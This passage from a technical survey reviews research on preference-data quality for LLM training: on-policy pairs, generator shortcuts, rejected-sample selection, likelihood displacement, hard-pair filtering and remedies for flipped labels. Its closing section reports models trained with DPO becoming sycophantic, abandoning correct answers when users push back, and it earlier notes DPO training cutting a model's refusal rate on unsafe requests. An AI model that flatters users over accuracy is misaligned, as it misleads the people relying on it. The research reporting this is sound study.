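| −4.18 | 0 | 25.8 | 79.3 | 76.5 | 56.1 |
| −4.18 | 10% | 27.7 | 80.0 | 76.3 | 56.2 |
| −4.18 | 20% | 27.4 | 79.6 | 76.5 | 56.2 |

When the chosen responses were good, replacing a tenth of the pairs with on-policy data raised scores by 4.9 points on AlpacaEval and 1.4 on GSM8K, but lowered TruthfulQA by 1.9. When they were poor, the same replacement raised AlpacaEval by only 1.9 points. Pan and colleagues conclude that on-policy data amplifies the benefit of good chosen responses but can't make up for poor ones.

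The two starting sets also differ in their rejected responses, so the comparison is confounded. The scores in the first row match those of the best-over-low pairs in the tier experiment, and those in the fourth row match low over worst. But the mean chosen score of −4.18 belongs to the medium tier, and medium over worst scored 26.7. If medium over worst is the right starting point for the poor set, on-policy pairs added only 1.0 point to it.

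Stronger rejected responses alone probably don't explain the larger gain, since better rejected responses slightly lowered the AlpacaEval score in the tier experiment. Raising the share of on-policy data above 10% didn't help further. The 20% mixture did no better, and the run in which the model wrote every rejected response reached 37.6. That run used ordinary samples drawn during training instead of the best of eight, so the kind of sample may matter as much as the share. Pan and colleagues also warn that too much on-policy data can make training unstable.

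### One pair of generators or many

Geng and colleagues' recipe uses no on-policy data. One model writes every chosen response and a smaller one writes every rejected response, so any consistent difference between the two models' writing also predicts the label. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues worked out how well such differences predict it in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026).

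Take a feature that a response either has or lacks, such as bullet points, and let $p_c$ and $p_r$ be the shares of chosen and rejected responses that have it. Someone who sees only this feature guesses that the response with bullet points is the chosen one, and tosses a coin if both or neither have them. Let $a$ be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has bullet points, and $b$ the share in which only the rejected one does. The guess is right with probability

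$$a + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - a - b) = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(a - b)$$

Pairs in which both responses have bullet points add equally to $p_c$ and $p_r$, so $a - b$ equals $p_c - p_r$. If the rejected responses use bullet points more often, the guesser simply bets the other way. The accuracy is therefore

$$\text{Acc} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|$$

If the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%, this feature alone predicts the label 75% of the time. The derivation above holds whether or not the two models write independently, although Curci and colleagues assume that they do.

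The formula applies to desirable features too. If the larger model is right 80% of the time and the smaller one 60%, correctness predicts the label only 60% of the time, and bullet points would predict it better. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't change how well either feature predicts the label. Averaging across subjects can also hide the problem. Suppose the chosen responses use bullet points 40 points more often in mathematics and 40 points less often in coding. The overall difference is zero in an even mixture, but a model that can tell mathematics from coding can still use bullet points to predict 70% of the labels in each.

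When many models generate the responses, a model that often uses bullet points writes the chosen response in some pairs and the rejected one in others, so differences in bullet point use partly cancel out. They won't cancel out if all the stronger models often use bullet points, or if the judge ranks responses with bullet points higher.

To test this, Curci and colleagues started from the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, an open model. Many models had written the responses in that data, and an LLM judge had ranked them. The researchers kept the prompts but had a larger and a smaller model from the same family write new responses, and they always marked the larger model's response as chosen. Training on the original data raised OLMo2-1B-SFT's average score on four benchmarks by 4.80 points. With five new versions of the data, each using one pair of models, the change ranged from −0.88 to +0.67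 points and averaged −0.14.

The original data used a judge as well as many generators, so those figures don't measure the effect of diversity alone. Curci and colleagues therefore also built two pools without a judge. One mixed roughly the same models as the single pairs. For the other, they sorted nine models into three tiers by benchmark scores and always chose the response from the higher tier. The table gives average changes over seven benchmarks.

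| Trained model | Average single pair | Similar models, pooled | Nine models in tiers | Original data with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct | +0.55 | +0.79 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +0.82 | +1.21 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | +0.15 | +0.11 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | +0.14 | +0.49 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

The nine-model pool closed between a sixth and two-fifths of the gap for three of the trained models and none of it for Mistral. Even this may overstate the benefit of diversity, because Curci and colleagues sorted the nine models by their scores on IFEval, GSM8K and a coding test, which are also among the seven benchmarks, and most of the extra gain came from IFEval. The pool of similar models is a cleaner test, and it beat the average single pair by at most 0.4 points. Most of the original data's advantage therefore seems to come from the judge's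 labels or from the particular models that generated the responses.

The single pairs contain strong shortcuts. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the Qwen3 pairs and 87% of the Gemma 2 pairs, compared with 55% of pairs in the original data. In one OLMo 2 set, where chosen and rejected responses hardly differed in length, a simple classifier using 11 formatting features of responses to GSM8K problems scored a random chosen response above a random rejected one 83% of the time. The trained models also learned to rank pairs correctly much more often in the single-pair data than in the original data, without a matching gain on the benchmarks.

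Curci and colleagues have not shown that the shortcuts caused the poor results, because they didn't remove the shortcuts and train again, which they considered impractical on such varied data. Stronger bias also didn't always go with worse results. The Gemma pairs had the strongest length bias, yet Mistral gained the most from them, 0.80 points, which is more than it gained from the original data. The loss they used divides by length, which may have limited the harm.

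It is harder to explain why data from Geng and colleagues' single pair of models matched judged data from many models. Benchmarks account for part of the difference from Curci and colleagues' results. Curci and colleagues used no judged chat test, while AlpacaEval supplied about a third of the gain for Tülu-3-8B-SFT. Without AlpacaEval, Tülu's average gain would fall from 6.2 points to 4.4, still far above any single-pair result from Curci and colleagues.

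The trained models differed too. Geng and colleagues got their large gains on 7B and 8B models that had only been through SFT. Most of Curci and colleagues' models were finished chat models, which may have had less to learn. This difference can't explain the result for OLMo2-1B-SFT, but that model was the smallest in either set of experiments, and a small model may pick up formatting more easily than reasoning.

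The generators could also explain the difference in results. Curci and colleagues never tried Qwen2.5 3B over 1.5B, the pairing that worked for Geng and colleagues, and some of their pairings were far more unequal, such as Qwen3 32B over 0.6B. Finally, higher learning rates severely damaged models trained on their single-pair data, so they searched rates as low as $10^{-8}$, at which a model may hardly change. Training OLMo2-1B-SFT on the Qwen2.5 pairs and Tülu on the Qwen3 pairs would help show whether the trained model or the generators matter more.

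### Which sample to reject

Sampling many responses from one model avoids differences between generators, but the developer has to decide which samples to pair. The usual method is to draw five responses, score them with a reward model, and pair the highest-scoring with the lowest-scoring. In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, Xiao, Ye and colleagues (2025) tried to improve on this method by drawing up to 200 responses. They used UltraFeedback prompts and four starting models, two based on Llama 3 8B and two on Mistral 7B. Drawing more samples brought no lasting improvement and often made the trained models worse.

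To find out why, they classified each response by where its reward fell among the rewards for its prompt, which have mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They picked the responses with rewards nearest to $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$ and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$, along with the best and the worst. These seven positions give 21 pairings, and training all four models on each pairing took 84 runs.

Training usually worked best when the rejected response was the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$ rather than the worst one. With the rejected response fixed at $\mu - 2\sigma$, scores rose as the chosen response improved. Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled win rate of 48.2% on AlpacaEval 2 when trained to prefer the response at $\mu + 2\sigma$ over the one at $\mu - 2\sigma$, about three points more than when trained to prefer the best response over the worst. It reached only 34.6% with $\mu + 2\sigma$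 over $\mu + \sigma$. No pairing left a model worse than it was before training.

These results are compatible with Pan and colleagues' finding that degrading the rejected response adds little. Their worst response came from a set of only five, so it was much less extreme than the worst of 200 would be. If rewards follow a normal distribution, the worst of five samples is on average about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean, while the worst of 200 is about 2.7 below.

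Xiao and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the best-over-worst pairs had the lowest training loss but not the best test results. The worst sample may be broken text, such as an endlessly repeating sentence, which a model can learn to avoid without learning what makes an answer good. The model also rarely writes such a response, so training against it does little to correct the model's common mistakes. Training against a typical response would correct more of them, but the chosen and rejected responses would then be closer in quality, so the best choice of rejected response is plausibly somewhere between typical and worst.

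Estimating $\mu$ and $\sigma$ takes many samples, so Xiao and colleagues also propose using the worst of five random samples as the rejected response and the best of all available samples as the chosen one. They call the worst of five an effective substitute for $\mu - 2\sigma$. For normally distributed rewards it is nearer to $\mu - \sigma$, so the shortcut's success suggests that the rejected response's exact position in the reward distribution isn't critical as long as it isn't extreme.

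With the shortcut, all four models improved as the number of samples per prompt grew from 5 to 200, except that Llama-3-8B-Instruct dropped slightly after 100. At 400 samples, that model scored 49.1% with the shortcut and 42.0% when the rejected response was the worst of the 400. But an earlier published DPO run had already reached 48.2% with five samples per prompt, so a developer could generate 80 times as many samples and gain about a point on this test.

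### Responses that are too alike

The pairs at $\mu + 2\sigma$ over $\mu + \sigma$ did badly although both responses were good. A narrow gap gives the model less to learn from, and two good samples from one model may be nearly the same text. When they are, DPO is prone to likelihood displacement. For example, if both responses start with a log-probability of −100 and training lowers the chosen one to −110 and the rejected one to −130, then with $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit reward margin rises from 0 to 2 and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.13, but the model has become less likely to write either response.

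Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, showed that DPO can make the preferred answer less likely even with a single prompt and one-word answers. The prompt asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and the probability of "Yes" rose. When they trained Llama 3 8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but variants of the same word, such as lower-case "yes", became more likely. They call the first kind of displacement catastrophic and the second benign.

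The cause lies in how a model scores possible next tokens, which is by comparing its hidden state with a list of numbers for each token, called the token's unembedding. A preference update moves the hidden state toward the chosen token's unembedding and away from the rejected one's. In a toy version, "No" is chosen over "Never", and each unembedding is a single number that measures how strongly the token negates, with 1 for "No", 2 for "Never" and −1 for "Yes". The chosen number minus the rejected one is −1, so a step in that direction lowers the score of "No" by 1 and that of "Never" by 2, and raises the score of "Yes" by 1. If the three answers start at 85%, 10% and 5%, they end at about 68%, 3% and 29%. "No" is now more likely relative to "Never", as the label requires, but "Yes" is about six times as likely as before.

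In a real model the unembeddings also change during training, which works in favour of the chosen token, so the net effect depends on how similar the two responses are. For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score:

$$\text{CHES} = \langle H_w, H_l\rangle - \lVert H_w\rVert^2$$

$H_w$ is the sum of the model's hidden states over the chosen response, and $H_l$ is the same sum for the rejected one. A higher score means more similar responses and a greater risk of displacement. If $H_w$ is (3, 0), a rejected response at (3, 1) scores 0 and one at (0, 3) scores −9, so the first pair is riskier. The sums aren't divided by length, so a rejected response twice as long as the first, at (6, 2), scores 9.

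The theory behind the score assumes that hidden states can be adjusted freely, which is a strong simplification. But the score identified the pairs in UltraFeedback and another dataset that contributed most to displacement, while other measures of similarity did not.

Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a test of such requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Training had moved probability from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term for the chosen responses to the loss.

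Displacement is therefore a particular risk with on-policy pairs if a model's samples resemble one another. It can also occur when the two responses come from different models. In Geng and colleagues' harmful runs, where the chosen responses came from Qwen2.5 72B and the rejected ones from Qwen2.5 32B, both became less probable. These are strong models that may well write similar answers. A developer can detect displacement by recording the average log-probability of the chosen responses during training, but has to read some of the model's new responses to find out whether the displacement is benign.

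### Hard pairs

A pair can be hard to learn from because its responses are similar. It can also be hard because the label is wrong, the choice is a matter of taste, or the model can't yet recognise what makes one response better. Developers often delete pairs they suspect are hard for these reasons. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) supports that practice. The researchers measured difficulty by validation loss, which is the DPO loss on a pair the model hasn't trained on. In experiments with four SFT models on UltraFeedback, training on overly difficult pairs lowered the win rate by 9.4%.

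Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter—If You Train Them Right*, agree that hard pairs are bad for DPO but argue for keeping them. They treated a pair as harder the smaller the difference between its two ratings, which were already in the dataset, so measuring difficulty took almost no computation. About half of UltraFeedback's 61,000 pairs differ by less than one point. When they trained Llama 3 8B on 5,000 pairs at each of three levels of difficulty, it scored highest on AlpacaEval 2 after the easiest pairs and lowest after the hardest.

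Pang and colleagues' method, MixDPO, sorts the pairs from easy to hard and applies ordinary DPO to those with a rating difference of at least 0.5. It then runs SFT on the chosen responses from the remaining 7,387 pairs. They report that MixDPO outperformed DPO and several of its variants on three benchmarks with LLM judges. They also compared it with Gao and colleagues' method of filtering out hard pairs.

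It makes sense to use near-ties for SFT, which trains only on the preferred response. If both responses are good, it hardly matters which one is labelled as preferred, and the loss doesn't make the other, similar response less likely. But the SFT stage may also help for reasons mostly unrelated to difficulty. Pang and colleagues note that it counteracts DPO's tendency to produce overlong responses, and SFT on good responses from easy pairs might do the same.

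The two papers also measure different things, rating difference and validation loss. In the oven example, A over B has a small rating difference, but a model that has learned that raters like practical tips would easily predict the label. B over C could have a large rating difference but a high validation loss if the other pairs had trained the model to prefer charm to correct arithmetic. A filter on validation loss could then remove B over C, the pair most useful for correcting that preference. A filter on rating differences would keep B over C for DPO and move A over B to SFT.

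Validation loss depends on the model as well as on the pair. In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue that a pair's value does too, so a pair that helps one model may harm another. They estimated each pair's influence on the DPO loss for a set of validation pairs by comparing gradients, as LESS does, but used a dot product instead of a cosine so that the size of the gradients counts as well as their direction.

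Researchers trained Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama 3.2 1B on 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs, computed the influence of each pair using 3,000 validation pairs, and divided the training pairs into thirds by influence. They then continued training on each third and tested on 300 other pairs. Training on the least influential third made the models rank the test pairs worse, while training on the middle third steadily improved the models. With the most influential third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, although the average margin on the test pairs kept growing.

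The average margin and the average loss can rise together because the DPO loss falls very little when an already large margin grows. If two pairs both have a margin of 1, the average loss is 0.31. If one margin grows to 6 and the other falls to −1, the average margin rises from 1 to 2.5, but the average loss rises to 0.66. Zhang, Wang and colleagues infer that the most influential pairs overfit the model to a narrow group of preferences. They recommend keeping only pairs of medium influence.

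A score computed from a model's own gradients will always differ somewhat between models, so different scores alone are weak evidence that the right training data depends on the model. Curci and colleagues' results give some independent support for that idea. The same Gemma 2 pairs raised Mistral's average by 0.80 points and lowered OLMo2-1B-SFT's by 0.53. However, the benchmarks were only partly the same, and differences of this size could be noise.

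Computing influence for 5,000 pairs took almost ten hours on an H100, even with a model of only a billion parameters. Zhang, Wang and colleagues therefore replace it with two measures that need no gradients and together took five minutes. One is the implicit reward margin. The other is the difference in loss on a pair between the model and a second copy trained on the validation pairs.

Selecting pairs this way kept 50 to 64% of the data and raised win rates by an average of 13.58% over training on all of it. Random subsets of demonstrations have sometimes beaten the full pool too, so this comparison alone doesn't show that the selection method caused the gain. The measures take little enough compute that a developer who reuses someone else's filtered preference data can rescore the unfiltered pairs with the model they will train.

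## Experiments that add errors on purpose

A filter for preference data is useful only if it removes more bad labels than good ones, but in real data nobody knows which labels are bad. Researchers can create known errors by swapping the chosen and rejected responses in a set share of pairs. Because they know which pairs they swapped, they can test remedies against those errors.

### The cost of random flips

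*Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (Gao, Alon and Metzler, 2024) was an early measurement of how errors in preference labels affect alignment. After SFT, T5-Large, a Google model with 770 million parameters, wrote eight responses to each prompt, which the researchers grouped into four pairs. A larger reward model supplied the correct labels. The researchers corrupted between 5% and 50% of the labels, ran DPO, and used the same reward model to measure how often the trained model's responses beat those of the SFT model.

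When fewer than 30% of the labels were wrong, each additional 10 percentage points of errors lowered the win rate by less than 10 points. Above 40%, the same increase could lower it by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped at 45% errors, but at 50%, where the labels carry no information, it made the model worse.

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, plotted a similar curve for a newer model. They trained a 1.5B Qwen2.5 model on 19,852 UltraFeedback pairs, three times at each flip rate. A reward model then compared it with a model trained by DPO on the original labels, so a score of 50% means no loss. The model scored 45.9% with 10% of labels flipped at random, 41.7% with 20%, and 34.5% with 30%. The score fell by about four points at each of the first two steps and by about seven at the third.

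The original UltraFeedback labels contain errors too. *PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) reports that a reward model from the same series as Luo and colleagues' judge disagrees with 22.9% of the labels on held-out UltraFeedback pairs. If the reward model is right in those cases, flipping 30% of labels at random raises the share of wrong ones from about 23% to 39%, since some flips correct an existing error. Luo and colleagues' curve may therefore start at an error rate close to where Gao and colleagues' curve steepens.

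### Close pairs and shared causes

Random flips are equally likely on pairs with a clear winner and on close pairs, while real labellers probably make more mistakes on close ones. Gao and colleagues imitated this by making the chance of a flip depend on the gap between the two responses' reward scores. When they set the overall error rate to 20% for summarization, a pair with a gap of one point got the wrong label 25% of the time, and a pair with a gap of four points about 1%. In a third version, they added a random error to each score, as an inaccurate reward model might. At equal error rates, all three kinds of noise did about the same harm.

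Random flips were therefore at least as harmful as errors on close pairs. But the errors in all three versions are independent across pairs, and none of the versions includes a judge who regularly prefers the longer or more charming response.

Luo and colleagues simulated labeling errors in a simple model where the true preference depends on a weighted sum of features. They flipped labels either at random or according to a feature unrelated to the true preference. Averaged over flip rates from 10% to 40%, the weights DPO estimated pointed about 22° away from the true weights with random flips and 34° away with feature-based flips. With correct labels, the error was about 9° in both designs. Most experiments with language models use only random flips, which were the milder kind of error in this simulation.

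### Wrong demonstrations among right ones

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, mixed wrong answers into demonstrations used to train GPT-4o. Each training set contained 6,000 examples from coding, finance, health or law, of which 10, 25, 50, 75 or 90% were correct. For every subject except coding, they tested obvious and subtle errors separately. An LLM judge graded each model on 100 questions from the subject it was trained on.

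In finance, health and law, performance rose sharply as the correct share went from 10% to 25%, then levelled off. Coding improved more gradually. The early recovery may be partly due to greedy decoding, which the researchers used in testing. With greedy decoding, the model can still output a correct answer that makes up only a quarter of the data, if the wrong answers vary enough that no single one is as common. GPT-4o could also give most of the right answers before training.

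The paper is inconsistent about small error rates. The abstract says that 10 to 25% incorrect data "dramatically" degrades performance, but the results section calls the effect of the same amount insignificant. The point plotted for 100% correct data is GPT-4o without fine-tuning, which got 96 to 100% of the questions right. The paper doesn't include a model fine-tuned on entirely correct data, so some of the gap between the fine-tuned models and GPT-4o may come from fine-tuning rather than from errors.

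According to the paper, correct data dilutes the effect of errors. But every training set had 6,000 examples, so adding correct examples meant removing wrong ones, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. A direct test would keep the number of wrong examples at, say, 600 and add 600, 5,400 or 54,000 correct ones. The SFT loss depends on the proportions of correct and wrong examples, so dilution should work, provided the added examples cover the same kinds of question as the wrong ones.

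Wrong answers do less harm when the training data mark them as wrong. *Critique-Guided Distillation for Robust Reasoning via Refinement* (2025) describes training on 25,000 examples that each pair a student's answer with a critique. The average benchmark score was 38.6% when all the student answers were correct, 39.9% when half were, and 36.8% when none were. Each score comes from a single model, so the lead of the half-correct set could be chance, but even with no correct student answers, the score was only 1.8 points lower than with all correct ones.

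### Dropping suspect pairs

The simplest remedy for bad preference labels is to delete the pairs most likely to have them. Gao and colleagues kept only pairs whose reward gap implied at least a given level of confidence about which response was better. An 80% threshold, which corresponds to a gap of 1.39, removed more than half of the data but still improved the model when errors fell mainly on close pairs or came from inaccurate reward scores. It didn't help with random flips, which are just as common among pairs with a wide gap. A 99% threshold removed so much data that the model got worse with every kind of noise.

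This filter assumes that errors concentrate on close pairs and that the developer can measure the gap. Gao and colleagues measured the gap with the reward model that had defined the correct labels, so they had better information than a developer would. They also tried stronger regularization, with a higher $\beta$ or more dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training), but neither reduced the damage in general.

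Another approach is to drop the pairs whose labels the model being trained contradicts. Liang and colleagues' method, ROPO, combines this kind of filtering with a loss that gives such pairs less weight. Cho and colleagues compared it with ordinary DPO by training a 7B Qwen2.5 model with each on Nectar, a comparatively clean dataset. ROPO won 69.3% of comparisons when 30% of the labels were flipped, but only 25.9% with the original labels. On a second dataset it won 68.7% with flips and 50.3% without, so the harm from unnecessary filtering varies a good deal.

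### Softened and corrected labels

Label smoothing keeps every pair but treats its label as only probably right. Let $\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l)$ be the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, and $\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$ the loss with the label reversed. For a flip rate $\epsilon$, the smoothed loss, often called conservative DPO or cDPO, is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{smooth}} = (1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) + \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)$$

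Smoothing stops the model from assigning a probability near 100% to any one label, but it also weakens a preference that the flips have already weakened. If one response is always better and 20% of labels are flipped, 80% of the labels favour it. Smoothing at the same rate lowers the target to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2).

The noise-corrected loss, which Chowdhury and colleagues proposed, does the reverse. Roitman gives it as

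$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{robust}} = \frac{(1-\epsilon)\,\mathcal{L}(y_w, y_l) - \epsilon\,\mathcal{L}(y_l, y_w)}{1-2\epsilon}$$

Suppose response B is better than response C, the model favours B by a margin of 1, and $\epsilon$ is 0.2. The ordinary loss is 0.31 if the label is correct and 1.31 if it is flipped. The corrected losses are −0.02 and 1.65. Random flips affect 20% of labels, so the average corrected loss is 0.8 × (−0.02) + 0.2 × 1.65, or 0.31, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

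The correction only works as an average over many labels, and most pairs have only one label. The corrected loss on a pair also has no lower limit. At $\epsilon = 0.2$, once the margin is large, each additional unit of margin lowers the loss by about a third. A model that can memorise its training pairs can therefore keep lowering the loss by growing more confident in every label, including the flipped ones.

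Both losses assume that flips are random and that the developer knows their rate. Kim, Verma and colleagues soften each pair's label separately in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). Their method, DPO-PRO, starts with an estimate $q$ of the probability that the first response is better, for example from several votes or an LLM judge, and moves it against the model's current preference by

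$$\sqrt{\rho\, q(1-q)}$$

where $\rho$ sets the strength of the correction. If $q$ is 0.6, $\rho$ is 0.1 and the model already favours the first response, the target falls to 0.445, which pushes the model back. If $q$ is 0.95, the target falls only to 0.88. The method assumes that $q$ is roughly right. With a single yes-or-no label, $q$ is 0 or 1, the correction is zero, and the method reduces to ordinary DPO.

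Kim and colleagues report that DPO-PRO beat the alternatives on UltraFeedback at every noise level when a reward model judged the responses. But in their figures for 30% label switching, DPO had a win rate of 28.2% and the best DPO-PRO setting had 27.8%. At 60% switching, DPO-PRO reached up to 24.1%, against 21.8% for DPO, but when more than half of the labels are wrong, a method can do better by learning less from them. In a second task, writing reward functions for a public-health programme, DPO-PRO's score rose from 35.3% with clean labels to 63.9% with 30% switching, while DPO's fell from 55.0% to 45.0%. Noise is unlikely to have improved the training data that much, so these results may vary a lot from run to run.

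### PLC-DPO

Dropping and softening both waste a flipped pair that could be useful if a developer turned it round. PLC-DPO tries to do this during training. It treats each pair as a mixture of three cases: clean (the label is right), flipped (it is wrong) and tied (neither response is clearly better). The evidence is the pair's implicit reward margin. The method subtracts a running average of recent margins and divides by their standard deviation to get a score $z$, then sets the weights

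$$q_{\text{clean}} \propto \pi_{\text{clean}}\, e^{z/\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \quad q_{\text{flip}} \propto \pi_{\text{flip}}\, e^{-z/\tau_{\text{dir}}}, \quad q_{\text{tie}} \propto \pi_{\text{tie}}\, e^{-|z|/\tau_{\text{tie}}}$$

Each $\pi$ is a fixed starting weight, and each $\tau$ sets how quickly the weights respond to $z$. In the main experiments, $\tau_{\text{dir}}$ is 0.55 and $\tau_{\text{tie}}$ is 1.15. If the starting weights were equal, a pair one standard deviation below the average margin would count as 2% clean, 91% flipped and 6% tied. The loss uses these weights to combine ordinary DPO, DPO with the label reversed, and a term that discourages large margins in either direction. Training begins with ordinary DPO, and corrections are stronger for pairs where one weight is much larger than the others.

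PLC-DPO doesn't need a flip rate, but it assumes that a low margin is a sign of a bad label. Because it subtracts the average margin, it can count a pair as flipped even when the model ranks the two responses in the same order as the label. For example, if margins average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has a $z$ of −1.

Cho and colleagues report that PLC-DPO had a mean win rate of 60.5% against DPO over 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, compared with 55.5% for the next-best method, which they call rDPO. They added no errors to the datasets in these tests, so the average is weak evidence about noise. PLC-DPO averaged 60.7% on UltraFeedback and about 50% on two cleaner datasets. Its highest average, 74.3%, came from HH-Golden, which replaces the chosen responses in an older dataset with better ones and should therefore contain few reversed labels.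 rDPO did even better on HH-Golden, at 78.9%. Cho and colleagues cite a paper on separating length from quality as the source of rDPO, so it may not be the noise-corrected loss that usually has that name.

The experiments with added flips are more relevant. With 30% of the labels flipped, PLC-DPO beat DPO trained on the same labels in 72.3% of comparisons on Nectar and 69.5% on the second clean dataset. These win rates were slightly higher than ROPO's. With the original labels, PLC-DPO did no worse than DPO.

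### The same test for each remedy

Luo and colleagues compared several remedies, including their own method, RW-DPO, in the experiment that produced their DPO curve. RW-DPO first trains a model with DPO, then lowers the weight of pairs whose labels conflict strongly with the model's predictions, and can reverse a label if the conflict is strong enough. All scores are win rates against a model trained with DPO on the original labels.

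| Method | Main assumption | No flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Labels are correct | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing | Random flips at a known rate | | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Noise-corrected loss | Random flips at a known rate | | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | Low margins indicate bad labels | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| RW-DPO | The first DPO run gets most preferences right | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

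Smoothing did worse than no remedy, even though it used the true flip rate. The noise-corrected loss undid most of the damage when 10% of the labels were flipped, but only about a third of it when 30% were. The other two methods showed no damage, and they did better than DPO even when no labels were flipped.

That last result suggests that finding the flipped labels isn't the only source of the gain. Luo and colleagues calculated the share of each method's total correction that went to flipped pairs. For PLC-DPO, the shares were 10, 20 and 30% at the three flip rates, exactly what chance would give. For RW-DPO, they were 26, 43 and 51%, yet its win rates were no better overall. Both methods may help mainly by limiting how hard DPO fits its training pairs. Stopping ordinary DPO earlier at each flip rate would help to test this.

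Cho and colleagues found that PLC-DPO did identify random flips. At a 20% flip rate, the average flipped weight was 0.47 for pairs they had flipped and 0.20 for the rest. They averaged this weight over training, while Luo and colleagues used the final model after two epochs, which may have memorised many wrong labels by then.

No method can find every flip from a single label per pair. Luo and colleagues prove that when a label is equally likely to be faithful or reversed, the best guess about which it is will be wrong 40% of the time for a pair with a 60% preference and 10% of the time for a pair with a 90% preference, even if the true preferences are known exactly. Their method can reliably recover all the flips in a set of 20,000 pairs only if raters would agree about each pair more than 99.99% of the time. In the language-model runs, it flagged about 30% of the flipped pairs and 11 to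 13% of the unflipped pairs.

### Remedies when errors cluster

A method that relies on the model's own margins can fail when many errors have the same cause. If labellers choose a charming but wrong response over a correct one in 80% of pairs that offer this choice, DPO will learn to prefer the charming response. A method that reverses labels that conflict with the model's preferences will then make the other 20% wrong too.

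The noise-corrected loss has a similar problem. If these pairs make up a quarter of the data and every other label is right, the overall error rate is 20%. Correcting for a uniform 20% error rate turns the observed 20% preference for B into (0.2 − 0.2)/0.6, or zero. The correction therefore raises the preference for the wrong answer from 80% to 100%.

In one test, PLC-DPO failed to find errors that weren't spread evenly. Cho and colleagues flipped labels only on what they call hard pairs. With 5% of labels flipped, the average flipped weight was 0.07 for the reversed pairs and 0.28 for the others, so the method treated the wrong labels as more reliable than the right ones. It picked out the reversed pairs better than chance only when 30% of labels were flipped. In Luo and colleagues' simulation of flips that depend on a feature, the best remedy reduced the error in direction only from 34°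 to 32°.

Correcting a shared bias requires information from outside the labels. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) describes one source, a small set of trusted pairs built for a comparison method that needs them. The researchers drew 256 pairs from across the categories of a summarization dataset, had three LLMs judge each pair, and reversed a label only when all three disagreed with it. LLMs can share a bias too, so a developer may want people to check some of the pairs. A category that makes up a tenth of the data would supply about 26 pairs, which is enough to notice if most of its labels are wrong but too few to tell a 10% error rate from a 20% one.

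## Experiments on unwanted behaviour learned from training data

A model can learn unwanted behaviour from training data that looks fine to a careful reader. To detect this, researchers test behaviour absent from the training examples, such as how the model responds when a user disputes a correct answer. The results help developers judge how much they can achieve by checking examples one at a time.

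### Sycophancy from neutral preference pairs

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, measured one form of it in Olmo 3 7B, an open model whose developers released a version from each stage of training. They used 1,000 MMLU questions that every model in the study answered correctly, and challenged each answer with 11 replies, such as "Are you sure?" and "That's wrong! Try again." Olmo 3 switched to a wrong answer 12.5% of the time after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

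About half of the preference pairs follow Geng and colleagues' recipe, with Qwen3-32B generating every chosen response and Qwen3-0.6B every rejected one. For most of the others, GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT model on each kind separately.

| Training after SFT | Switches to a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on all the preference data | 31.6% |
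| DPO on pairs labelled by model size | 38.1% |
| DPO on pairs labelled by a judge | 21.1% |
| DPO on pairs labelled by model size, with the labels swapped | 0.6% |
| SFT on the chosen responses | 21.3% |

The run with swapped labels is the most informative control because it changed only which response in each pair counted as chosen. Swapping the labels isn't a remedy, though, because it also cut MMLU accuracy from 56.3% to 39.3%. Part of that drop occurred because the model often failed to give a readable answer within the length limit. Training with six other losses that contrast chosen with rejected responses gave rates between 32% and 45%, so the effect is not specific to DPO.

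Someone reading the pairs one by one would reasonably conclude that they discourage sycophancy. Only 4% of the pairs involve more than one turn, and a search for users correcting a fact found 11 examples, none sycophantic. An LLM judge found that 5.9% of chosen responses and 6.4% of rejected ones agreed with a view the user had expressed. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a false claim by the user, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time.

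Blank and colleagues' explanation starts from the generators. If model $C$ writes every chosen response and model $R$ every rejected one, the reward that best accounts for the labels is

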